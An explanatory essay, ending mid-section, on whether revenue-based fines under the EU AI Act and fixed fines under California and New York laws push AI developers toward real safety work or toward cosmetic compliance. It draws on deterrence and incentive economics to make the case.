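# Do large revenue-based fines make AI companies safer, or only better documented?

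## Which fines AI companies face and what they must do to avoid them

A revenue-based penalty is a fine whose maximum is a percentage of the company's revenue (called "turnover" in EU law), usually its worldwide revenue for the preceding financial year. The European Union has long used such penalties in competition cases and more recently in privacy law, where the ceiling is 4%. In 2024 it extended them to AI with the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can be used for many tasks. California and New York have passed laws with fines for the largest AI developers, but in fixed dollar amounts.

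A company threatened with a large fine can respond with real safety effort, which is spending or decisions that make harm less likely or less severe. Examples include better safeguards, stronger security or a delayed release. It can also respond with paper compliance, which legal scholars also call "cosmetic compliance" and which consists of documents, policies and procedures that satisfy a reviewer without lowering risk.

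The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model gives useful help to someone who wants to grow a dangerous virus. The developer could delay the release by two months while its engineers build a filter for such requests and outsiders try to get around it. Or it could write a long risk assessment that describes the existing safeguards and rates the remaining risk as acceptable, have a new committee sign it, and release the same model on the original date. The regulator receives a file in both cases, and the second file may be neater. Documents can be useful, since engineers can hardly fix a flaw that nobody recorded, so "paper compliance" refers only to documents that change nothing.

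Whether a company can avoid a fine through documentation alone depends on which duty the fine enforces. The European, Californian and New York laws differ a good deal on this.

### The AI Act's fines for model providers

According to the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, the point at which 3% comes to €15 million. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and must have done one of four things:

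- infringed the Act's provisions on such models;
- ignored a request for documents or information, or answered it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- failed to carry out a measure that the Commission requested;
- withheld access to the model when the Commission wanted to evaluate it.

The 3% ceiling applies to all four, so a provider that hides a test result faces the same maximum fine as one that leaves a serious danger unaddressed. The Act has a lower tier of 1% or €7.5 million for misleading information, but *Chapter XII* (artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy) applies it to answers given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk products. It does not apply to what a model provider tells the Commission about its model.

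The first item on the list brings in two sets of duties. One set, in the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two of these requirements unless the model poses systemic risk. Nearly all of this work is writing. The technical documentation must include the results of the model's evaluation, so someone has to evaluate the model, but a competent legal department can handle most of the rest.

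*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets further duties for providers of models "with systemic risk", the most capable ones. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Commission can, at least in principle, fine a company for breaching these duties even if its documents are in perfect order. But Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough.

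The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills part of that gap. The European Commission describes its Safety and Security chapter as state-of-the-art practices for managing systemic risk. Until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. Those that don't sign must do so in some other adequate way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. Meta had not as of May, according to Joel Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Signatories get "increased trust", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, while Christoph writes that non-signatories can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

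Signing can also affect the size of a fine, because the Commission must take into account the commitments that a provider has made in a code of practice. This could work as a mitigation credit, a reduction in a fine because the company had a compliance program, reported itself or cooperated. The wording refers to commitments "made", so the Commission must decide how much weight to give a commitment that the company later neglected. A company that signs can still be found to have broken the law. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, state that the codes create no presumption of conformity.

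### From an informal talk to a withdrawal

The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises model providers, has increasingly strong formal powers but prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues." It uses its formal powers when these talks do not settle its concerns, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, which cites the office's published answers to common questions. Models that came onto the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

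The European Commission's first formal step is to request documents and information from the provider under *Article 91*. It can request any documentation the provider was already required to write, and any other information it needs to assess compliance.

The next step is an evaluation of the model itself. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows one if the information from the first step was insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. This affects a provider's choice between documentation and safety work, because a complete and persuasive file removes the first of these grounds for testing the model. The AI Office can still use the second, but it has to decide to do so.

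Once the AI Office decides to evaluate a model, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to the source code, the weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behavior) and the computers that run the model. The Commission may demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the company to prepare the model for the test.

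The European Commission's text of *Article 93* lets the Commission, as a last step, order a provider to meet its documentation duties, implement mitigation measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can order mitigation measures only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The provider can avoid the order by offering its own commitments, which the Commission may then make binding.

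In urgent cases the Commission can act without going through every enforcement step. The implementing regulation allows it to keep a model off the market as an interim measure if it makes an initial finding of infringement and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. For some companies this would do more financial damage than the fine. A developer that earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, all of it from one model, would lose 3% of its annual revenue after about 55 days of exclusion.

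Imposing a fine takes longer. The Commission first sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of no more than 50 pages. It can impose the fine up to five years after the conduct. Each information request or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period, normally up to a limit of ten years. The Court of Justice of the European Union can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

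Staffing may be the tighter limit. Christoph describes the unit for models with systemic risk as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for this supervision by 2030. Reading documents takes fewer specialists than testing models, so a shortage would probably push the AI Office toward reviewing documents.

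### Chatbots, image generators and the daily penalty

The Act treats AI models separately from AI systems, which are the products that companies build on them. Since the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office has been the sole supervisor of most systems that run on the provider's own model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. It also gained the power to impose periodic penalties for these systems, which it cannot do for models. The penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply. The AI Office can use them to make a company submit to an investigation or inspection, answer a formal information request, take corrective action or keep a binding commitment.

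For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a daily charge of 5% of a day's turnover is about $6.8 million. It would have to run for 219 days to equal a one-time fine of 3% of annual revenue. The daily charge is useful for ending delay, and a company that complies promptly pays nothing.

The amendments did not change Article 101. Its sentence on how to set amounts mentions a "periodic penalty payment", but the article grants only a power to fine. A provider that fails to mitigate a systemic risk in its model can therefore be fined up to the 3% ceiling, but cannot also be charged a daily penalty.

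The largest possible fine, 7% of turnover or €35 million, applies to prohibited practices, and one of the newest prohibitions comes close to penalizing how a system behaves. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned placing on the market systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, the ban covers systems intended for this, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the output. An inspector can test whether they block such output by typing requests into the product. Dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking have no comparably simple test and fall under the looser duty to mitigate.

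### Fixed sums in California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies its fines to "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. They must publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, the state can fine a company for failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a statement the law forbids (in essence, a false or misleading one about catastrophic risk), failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

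As amended, New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties as California's SB 53. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum compares the two laws clause by clause in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The maximum fine in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act also lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) and requires large developers to register with the state's Department of Financial Services or pay $1,000 a day.

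These amounts are small compared with the European maximum. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. The Californian maximum of $1 million per violation is about ten and a half minutes' revenue. California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to reach the European figure, and the penalty clause has no rule for counting them. The gap is narrower for smaller companies. At $500 million in revenue, 3% is $15 million, fifteen times the Californian maximum.

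Some bills base fines on something other than revenue. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set the main penalty at up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million. The penalty applied only to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so missing paperwork alone would not have triggered it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would fine a developer at least $1 million for each day it deployed an advanced system without going through a federal testing program.

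### Which duties a document can satisfy

The table groups the duties that large developers can be fined for breaching according to what compliance requires, rather than the size of the fine. The European column covers only models.

| Duty | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Can documents alone meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write or publish documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Yes, without undue delay | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, once the company has noticed the incident |
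| Follow one's own framework | Only through the Code or binding commitments | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the framework promises |
| Evaluate the model | Yes, for systemic risk | No specific test | No specific test | No |
| Mitigate risk and secure the model | Yes, for systemic risk | As far as the framework promises | As far as the framework promises | No |

The third row, fines for breaking one's own framework, is the least settled. These fines do connect the document to conduct, because a company that promises to withhold a model above a certain danger threshold and then releases it has committed a violation. But the company decides what to promise. Both state laws prescribe topics that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, mitigations, security and the use of outside assessors, but as Gluck points out, neither explicitly mandates any particular test. A developer that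 commits itself to "appropriate" safeguards faces little legal risk from the clause. Naming a threshold and a consequence increases that risk, so the clause discourages precise commitments.

A developer may also rewrite its framework if a commitment becomes expensive, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The main restraint is then publicity, which works only if customers, employees or legislators read the new version and object.

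California's rule on false statements applies even to a developer that promises little. If the developer reports a test it never ran, the Attorney General can sue over the report, whether or not the model ever harms anyone. The state would need evidence from inside the company to bring that case. That evidence could come from employees who work on critical safety risks, whom SB 53 protects from retaliation when they go to the authorities. Gluck found no such protection in the New York law.

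## Deterrence theory: how large a fine must be to change a decision

How easily a regulator can find such evidence matters as much as the size of the fine. Economists combine the two in the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. If a company has a 5% chance of paying a $1.5 billion fine, its expected penalty is $75 million.

### When breaking the rule pays

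In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker treated lawbreaking as a choice like any other. People commit an offense if they expect it to leave them better off than other uses of their time and money. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offense as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the gain from the offense, f is the fine, p is the probability of conviction, and U converts money into satisfaction. For someone who is neutral toward risk, and so cares only about the average outcome, this simplifies to Y − pf.

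A fine F therefore deters a risk-neutral company if p × F is greater than its gain g from the violation, so p must exceed g/F.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could gain $1 billion by releasing a model two months early, before its engineers have finished a safeguard that the AI Act requires. The maximum fine is 3% of revenue, or $1.5 billion. With a 5% chance of paying it, the company would still gain $925 million on average. The fine deters this release only if the chance of paying it is above two thirds. If the chance stayed at 5%, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion, or 40% of annual revenue.

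A two-thirds chance would be hard to reach, because the AI Office has to notice the problem, decide to pursue it, establish intention or negligence, and defend its decision in court. If it succeeded at each step half the time, the company would pay in about 6% of cases, and the fine might still be well below the maximum.

The gain is harder to estimate. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) give the example of a firm that discharges a pollutant and gains by saving the cost of transporting it to a disposal site. A developer that skips a safeguard saves engineers' time and computing power, but the earlier revenue and the lead over its rivals are probably worth far more. A regulator could estimate the savings from the company's accounts, but even the company would largely be guessing at the value of a two-month lead.

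Companies also have to guess the probability of being fined. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) point out in *Law, Public Enforcement of* that behavior depends on the perceived probability, which may differ from the true one. If a regulator hires more inspectors, companies may take a while to notice and adjust. Under a new law, they have few past cases on which to base an estimate.

### The efficient fine

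Economists usually recommend a fine equal to the harm, h, divided by the probability of detection, p. The expected penalty is then p × h/p = h, so a company breaks the rule only if it gains more than others lose. Polinsky and Shavell trace the formula back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

A lawmaker has to decide whether to punish dangerous conduct or only actual harm. Polinsky and Shavell compare a penalty for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with a penalty for the spill if the tank ruptures. Either can work in principle. The penalty for the substandard tank can be much smaller because it only has to match the expected harm, so a company is more likely to have the money to pay it. But someone has to estimate the expected harm before anything has happened.

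The AI Act fines model providers for breaking its rules, whether or not harm follows. Suppose that releasing a model without a certain safeguard creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, an expected harm of $100 million. If the regulator always caught the omission, a $100 million fine would be enough. If it had only a 5% chance of catching the omission beforehand, the efficient fine would be $2 billion, somewhat above the Act's 3% ceiling, which is $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. A regulator that waited for the disaster would have to charge $100 billion.

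By the efficient standard, a company that gains $1 billion in this example should go ahead, since its gain is ten times the expected harm. That conclusion counts the company's gain as a gain for society. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubted that this was a useful way to think about offenses and asked what evidence there was that society values the satisfaction an arsonist gets. His doubt partly applies to AI releases too. Some of what a developer gains by being first comes from new value for users, but some comes from customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival. A regulator that doesn't count the second part as a gain for society should aim for more deterrence than a fine of h/p provides.

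### Large fines and few inspections

A 5% chance of a $1.5 billion fine, a 1% chance of a $7.5 billion fine and a 0.1% chance of a $75 billion fine all carry an expected penalty of $75 million. Inspections cost the state money, while a fine merely moves money from the company to the treasury. In Becker's model with risk-neutral offenders, the cheapest policy is therefore to lower the probability of a fine "arbitrarily close to zero" and raise its size to keep the expected penalty the same. Becker suggested that similar reasoning might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished offenders severely but convicted few of them.

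Raising fines instead of catching more violations would suit an AI Office with few specialists, but the AI Act rules this out by capping fines at 3% of revenue. Once a fine reaches the cap, only a higher probability of detection can add deterrence, and that takes more staff, more testing or more informants.

Even without a ceiling, the argument depends on how offenders feel about risk. Becker cites studies of seven felonies which found that the likelihood of conviction usually affected crime more than the severity of the punishment. In his model, this means the offenders liked risk, and people who like risk respond poorly to a rare but enormous fine. A company that dislikes risk would respond strongly to it. But Polinsky and Shavell note that the best fine may then be well below the maximum, because the companies that break the rule anyway bear a risk they dislike.

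Economists tend to assume that large companies are risk-neutral, but AI startups may not be. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists overconfidence among the distortions in the AI industry, which is young and has many venture-backed companies. Founders who are sure that nothing will go wrong will also tend to underestimate their chance of being fined, and raising the maximum fine does little to correct that. Visible inspections might do more, and field experiments in other industries have measured their effects.

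Regulators' mistakes also weaken a fine. Clearing violators lowers the expected penalty for breaking the rule, and fining companies that obeyed makes obeying less attractive. If these two mistakes occur at rates a and b, the condition for deterrence becomes p × (1 − a − b) × F > g. With both rates at 10%, the developer in the earlier example must face an 83% chance of investigation, instead of 67%, to be deterred. Vague duties, such as the AI Act's duty to mitigate, probably raise both rates. Polinsky and Shavell note that companies that fear being wrongly found at fault often take excessive precautions. That extra effort may go into safety or into paperwork.

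Stigler raised a different problem with very high penalties. A thief who loses a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. To discourage the worse offense, the law has to punish it more severely. Economists call this added discouragement marginal deterrence. The AI Act's 3% ceiling is the same for every breach. If the Commission fined all breaches near that ceiling, a developer that had already released an unsafe model would risk little more by hiding the test results. The Commission can prevent this by fining lesser breaches well below the ceiling, but companies then have less reason to avoid them. It can also investigate more serious breaches more thoroughly, which raises their expected penalty without changing the fine.

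A low probability of detection also means that a regulator must offer a large discount to get companies to report their own violations. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, a risk-neutral violator reports itself only if the fine for doing so is below the expected penalty for staying silent. If a company faces a 5% chance of a $1.5 billion fine, the fine for reporting must be less than $75 million, a discount of more than 95%. Offering to halve the fine will mainly attract companies that already expect to be caught.

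### Revenue as the base

None of these formulas includes the company's revenue. The efficient fine depends on the harm and the probability of detection, and the deterrent fine depends on the gain and the same probability. Lawmakers use revenue because it is easy to observe and roughly indicates what a company can afford. Competition authorities have the longest experience with revenue-based fines. *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo, 2013) examines their consequences for cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices.

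Caps based on total turnover, such as the EU's 10% limit in competition cases, are higher for a company that sells many products than for a specialized company that commits the same offense in the same market. The AI Act's 3% ceiling works the same way. The table shows three invented developers that each gain $1 billion from the same breach.

| Developer | Revenue in the year that counts | Maximum fine at 3% | Chance of the maximum fine needed to deter |
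|---|---|---|---|
| Conglomerate with an AI division | $400 billion | $12 billion | Above 8.3% |
| AI-only company | $50 billion | $1.5 billion | Above 67% |
| AI-only company that has just grown from $10 billion to $30 billion | $10 billion | $300 million | No chance is high enough |

The conglomerate's model is no more dangerous than the others, yet its maximum fine is eight times that of the larger AI-only company. Since 3% is only a ceiling, the Commission could fine both companies $1.5 billion. That would be more even-handed but would give up the stronger deterrent against the conglomerate. A conglomerate might also move its AI division into a separate company, but this would lower the maximum fine only if the regulator ignored the parent's revenue. Bageri and colleagues mention that caps of this kind could lead firms to diversify too little, though they doubt that many firms choose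 their markets with fines in mind.

For the fast-growing company, the maximum fine depends heavily on which year's revenue the law counts. If it counts the year before the breach, the maximum is 1% of the company's current revenue, and the company comes out $700 million ahead even if it is certain to pay. If it counts the year before the Commission's decision, a long investigation raises the maximum to $900 million, or more if the company keeps growing, though the company will have had the use of its head start in the meantime. A company whose sales collapse during the investigation ends up with a lower maximum.

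Bageri and colleagues modelled another distortion, which arises when the authority sets the fine as a share of sales in the affected market. If β is the probability of a fine and φ is the share of revenue the authority takes, a cartel that stays in business throughout expects a profit of (1 − βφ) × revenue − costs. The fine therefore works like a sales tax, and the cartel passes part of it on by selling less at a higher price. In one simulation, with a 40% chance of a fine of 30% of revenue, the price rises from 65 to about 67. Consumer surplus, the value buyers get from a product beyond what they pay for it, is 11.35% lower than under an ordinary monopoly. If the authority stops the cartel after 70% of its natural life, the loss is 7.78%.

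This effect is probably minor for AI developers. A 5% chance of a 3% fine is equivalent to a 0.15% tax on revenue, too little to change prices much. But in the model, a penalty tied to sales gives a company a reason to reduce sales and no separate reason to make its product less dangerous.

Profit margins cause a third distortion. Bageri and colleagues found that the ratio of revenue to profit among companies the European Commission had convicted of price-fixing ranged from 5.8 for Nippon Electric Glass to 117.4 for Panasonic. Two such companies could make the same illegal profit and face fines that differ by a factor of 20 because one has thinner margins. For a software company that keeps 30% of its revenue as profit, a fine of 3% of revenue takes a tenth of the year's profit. Many AI developers have had no profit. Trout cites estimates that OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7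 billion. A 3% fine would have been $111 million and would have increased the loss, which investors were already covering, by about 2%.

Bageri and colleagues conclude that authorities should base fines on illegal profits, which economists can now estimate with reasonable precision. They would also abolish the caps, which are usually defended as a way to keep fines from bankrupting companies. They argue that a bankrupt firm can continue under new owners, that high fines discourage cartels in other industries, and that protecting indebted firms encourages borrowing.

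Bageri and colleagues' case is weaker for AI safety than for price-fixing. A cartel's profit can be seen in its prices, whereas the profit from skipping a safety test is hard to separate from the value of a head start. They also mention a model by Katsoulacos and Ulph in which companies cannot tell whether the authority will judge their conduct harmful. The best fine can then be low, or even zero, because a high one would deter harmless activities. Bageri and colleagues dismiss this for cartels, whose members know that they are doing wrong. A developer that has to decide whether its safeguards are "state of the art" is less sure whether it is complying.

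### Harms larger than the company

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows why liability fails to control the largest risks. It gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats a $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one because either takes everything. Lawyers call such a person or company "judgment-proof." An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility could lose no more than its $100 million. It might also spend too little on safety once the plant was running.

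A legal ceiling on fines has a similar effect on a company with plenty of money. Under the 3% rule, a developer with $50 billion in revenue faces a fine of at most $1.5 billion, whether the danger it ignored could cost society $2 billion or $2 trillion. Lawsuits by victims could add to what it pays.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe if a company pays only when it was negligent. Suppose that an AI company has $10 billion in assets and that its model has a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. A safeguard that costs $150 million would cut the chance to 1%. The safeguard is worth its cost to society because it reduces the expected harm by $1 billion. If the company must pay for any disaster it causes, the safeguard lowers its expected payment from $200 million to $100 million. That saving is less than the safeguard costs, so the company leaves it out. If the company pays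 only when it lacked the safeguard, installing it lowers the expected payment to zero. The company then saves $200 million for $150 million, so it installs the safeguard.

The AI Act's fines also require intention or negligence, so they have this advantage as long as the regulator can recognize proper care. If good documentation alone can pass for proper care, the company can save the $150 million and still avoid the fine.

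A government can also require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or liability insurance, a remedy that Shavell (2005) analyzed. The premium makes an insured company bear more of the cost of its risky activities. Whether insurance also makes the company more careful depends on how well the insurer can observe its precautions. An insurer can easily verify that a plant has a safety device but has more trouble checking how well the operators are trained. Shavell warned in his earlier article that insurance may weaken the incentive to take care when precautions are hard to check.

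Whether leading AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, considered a liability of $20 billion, most of which insurers could plausibly cover. He found it very implausible that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Many startups would probably go bankrupt. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money if investors did not panic. His figures date from mid-2025, and both companies' revenues have since grown several times over, so they are now better able to pay. Damages of more than $1 trillion would still exceed the net assets he reported for even the largest companies.

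Trout had argued in earlier work that this was the industry's main distortion, and says he was surprised to reach the opposite conclusion. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share influences their decisions more than the limit on what they could lose. He has no data for this intuition about two executives, but it fits the arithmetic of the early release, where the size of the gain decided the outcome.

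When no feasible fine is large enough, some economists propose penalties for individuals. A column on the economics site VoxEU about research by Bageri and colleagues argues for such penalties in cartel cases. It gives the example of banks, which governments hesitate to fine heavily because they might then have to rescue them. Article 101 of the AI Act fines the provider, so an executive who approves a premature release suffers only to the extent that the company passes on the cost.

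### Fines in a race between developers

The analysis so far assumes that each company decides alone, but the gain from an early release depends on what rivals do. *To regulate or not* (2019) introduced a simple mathematical model of such a race, and later work added punishments to it. Two teams compete over many rounds, averaging 100 in the main examples. In each round, a safe team pays a cost and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe team pays nothing and advances at a higher speed s. Both earn a little from sales along the way, and the winner takes a large prize. If the winner was unsafe, a disaster may wipe out everything it has earned.

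Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, worked out how the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. If both teams are safe, they share the prize. If both are unsafe, they get it s times as fast but may lose it in a disaster. Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe team that meets a safe one gets the whole prize, so unsafe behavior spreads through imitation unless the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). For teams that advance 1.5 times as fast when unsafe, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between these thresholds, unsafe behavior spreads even though all the teams would be better off if they were all safe.

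Han and colleagues then let safe teams punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. Punishing also slows the team that does it. If each team loses one unit of speed, the unsafe one drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the safe one stops. Unsafe behavior becomes much rarer in the middle range of risk, especially if punishment slows the safe team only a little and the unsafe team a lot. Even punishment that greatly slows the safe team helps there if it slows the unsafe team enough.

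Below the 33% threshold, the same strong punishment suppresses fast development that would have left the teams better off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They suggest rewarding safe teams while the level of risk is unknown, because rewards do not have this side effect. Once the risk is known to be high, they suggest punishing unsafe teams.

The term "over-regulation" may be too broad here, because a disaster in the model hurts only the team that caused it. A 30% chance of disaster therefore counts as acceptable if the developers gain enough from speed. If disasters also hurt people outside the industry, society should tolerate unsafe development in a smaller range of cases, possibly a much smaller one.

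Han and colleagues found that their results did not change when an inspector sometimes caught an unsafe team and took away its payoff for that round. An unsafe team racing against a safe one earns 2.4 units per round from sales, but winning the race brings a prize worth 150 units per round. Losing a round's sales therefore matters much less to the team than losing speed, which can make it lose the race. If real AI races are at all like this, an order that keeps a model off the market for two months would deter more than a fine of 3% of last year's revenue.

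In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) tried to get around the problem of unknown risk. In this version, teams may promise each other to be safe, and only those that break the promise are punished, either by the other team or by an outside institution such as the EU. A team that makes no promise may take risks openly, but most teams willing to promise will then act unsafely too. Unsafe behavior fell further in the middle range than with punishment alone, and fast development at low risk continued.

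California's fines for developers that break their own safety frameworks resemble this arrangement, except that the developers write their own promises. In the model, every promise is to be safe in every round, and any breach is visible afterwards.

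## Incentive theory: when a larger fine buys paperwork instead of safety

Regulators can check documents much more easily than safeguards. If compliance consists of several tasks, such as writing documents and building safeguards, a larger fine also affects how a company divides its effort among them. The condition for deterrence, that the expected penalty must exceed the gain, covers only the choice of whether to comply.

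### Teachers, builders and safety engineers

In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her students answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) cite the case in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* when discussing whether to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics of such pay also worried that honest teachers might neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach what the test covered.

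Holmstrom and Milgrom's other example is home remodeling. Few remodeling contracts penalize the builder for finishing late, even though delays are common and can be very disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often include such penalties. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is because commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, while homeowners mostly can't. A builder who loses money for each day of delay will spend less time on the details. If careless work makes the whole job worthless, the best contract in their model pays a fixed sum with no bonus or penalty for timing, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

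The mathematics shows when to reward a measured task (task 1) if nobody can measure the other one (task 2). The best reward is positive only if the following expression is positive:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on documentation and on safety work, respectively. C₁₂ is how much harder each task gets as the agent does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly safety work gets harder as the agent does more of it. Suppose B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 10. If the two tasks compete for the same engineers and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the expression B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂) equals −4, and the regulator should not reward documentation at all. If writing things down makes safety work easier and the ratio is −0.2, the expression equals 3, and the regulator should reward documentation.

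Much of the disagreement about fines and paperwork is about the sign of that ratio, which probably varies within a company. A lawyer can draft a copyright policy without taking time from the biosecurity team, but an engineer on that team who spends a month answering information requests has less time for biosecurity work.

The result also depends on how much work people would do without incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers put in some effort for a fixed wage because they don't dislike all work. AI developers have their own reasons for safety work, such as keeping customers and employees, so a fine aimed at the wrong thing could draw effort away from it. The fine can't have this effect on a company that would otherwise do no safety work.

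### A small model of the choice

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A company spends e on safety and d on paperwork. If it spends nothing, it has a probability p₀ of paying a fine F. Both kinds of spending lower that probability, and the company chooses them to minimize its total cost:

e + d + F·p₀·exp(−a√e − b√d)

The constants a and b measure how much each kind of spending lowers the chance of a fine. Let P be the third term, the expected penalty that remains. At the minimum, one more dollar spent on either activity reduces P by one dollar, so aP/(2√e) = 1 and bP/(2√d) = 1, or √e = aP/2 and √d = bP/2. Dividing the first by the second and squaring gives e/d = (a/b)².

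The ratio does not depend on the size of the fine, F. If the regulator mainly reads documents, so that a = 1 and b = 3, a tenth of the spending goes to safety. If the regulator mainly tests models, so that a = 3 and b = 1, nine tenths does.

The amounts do depend on F. The table gives e and d in units of $100 million and starts from a 5% chance of a $1.5 billion fine.

| Case | Safety spending | Paperwork spending |
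|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion fine, a = 1, b = 3 | $1.4 million | $12.3 million |
| $15 billion fine, a = 1, b = 3 | $7.0 million | $63.2 million |
| $15 billion fine, but paperwork beyond $12.3 million has no effect | $45.0 million | $12.3 million |
| $1.5 billion fine, a = 3, b = 1 | $12.3 million | $1.4 million |

A fine ten times as large raises safety spending about fivefold, but each extra dollar spent on safety comes with nine dollars spent on paperwork. Swapping the values of a and b while keeping the original fine does more for safety than the tenfold increase. The AI Act's 3% ceiling would also forbid that increase for a company with $50 billion in revenue. To change a and b, a regulator has to test models and give less weight to well-written files.

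The constant ratio is a product of the formula I have to assume for the probability, and other formulas give other results.

If the terms are linear (a·e and b·d) instead of square roots, the company spends only on the more effective activity, so with a = 1 and b = 3 it spends nothing on safety, however large the fine. If paperwork stops helping once the file is complete, as in the third row of the table, the company puts all further spending into safety, and a larger fine works well. If a document persuades the regulator only when backed by an equal amount of real testing, the company splits its spending evenly between the two.

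Safety work can also shrink in absolute terms. Suppose the company has 100 specialists, can't hire more, and gets some value from safety apart from avoiding the fine. With no fine, all 100 work on safety. As the fine grows, the company cares more about the chance of paying it, and with a = 1 and b = 3, the number working on safety falls toward 10.

The paperwork is itself a cost to society. Becker's case for very high fines and few inspections assumed that a fine only transfers money. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) added offenders who spend money to reduce their chance of being caught. Larger fines make them spend more on this, so the highest possible fine is no longer necessarily the best. The $63.2 million in the second row of the table pays people who could have done useful work instead.

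### Why a company may prefer not to look

A company can also lower its chance of a fine by knowing less about its own violations. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) analyzes this problem for companies liable for their employees' crimes, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) explains it with a numerical example.

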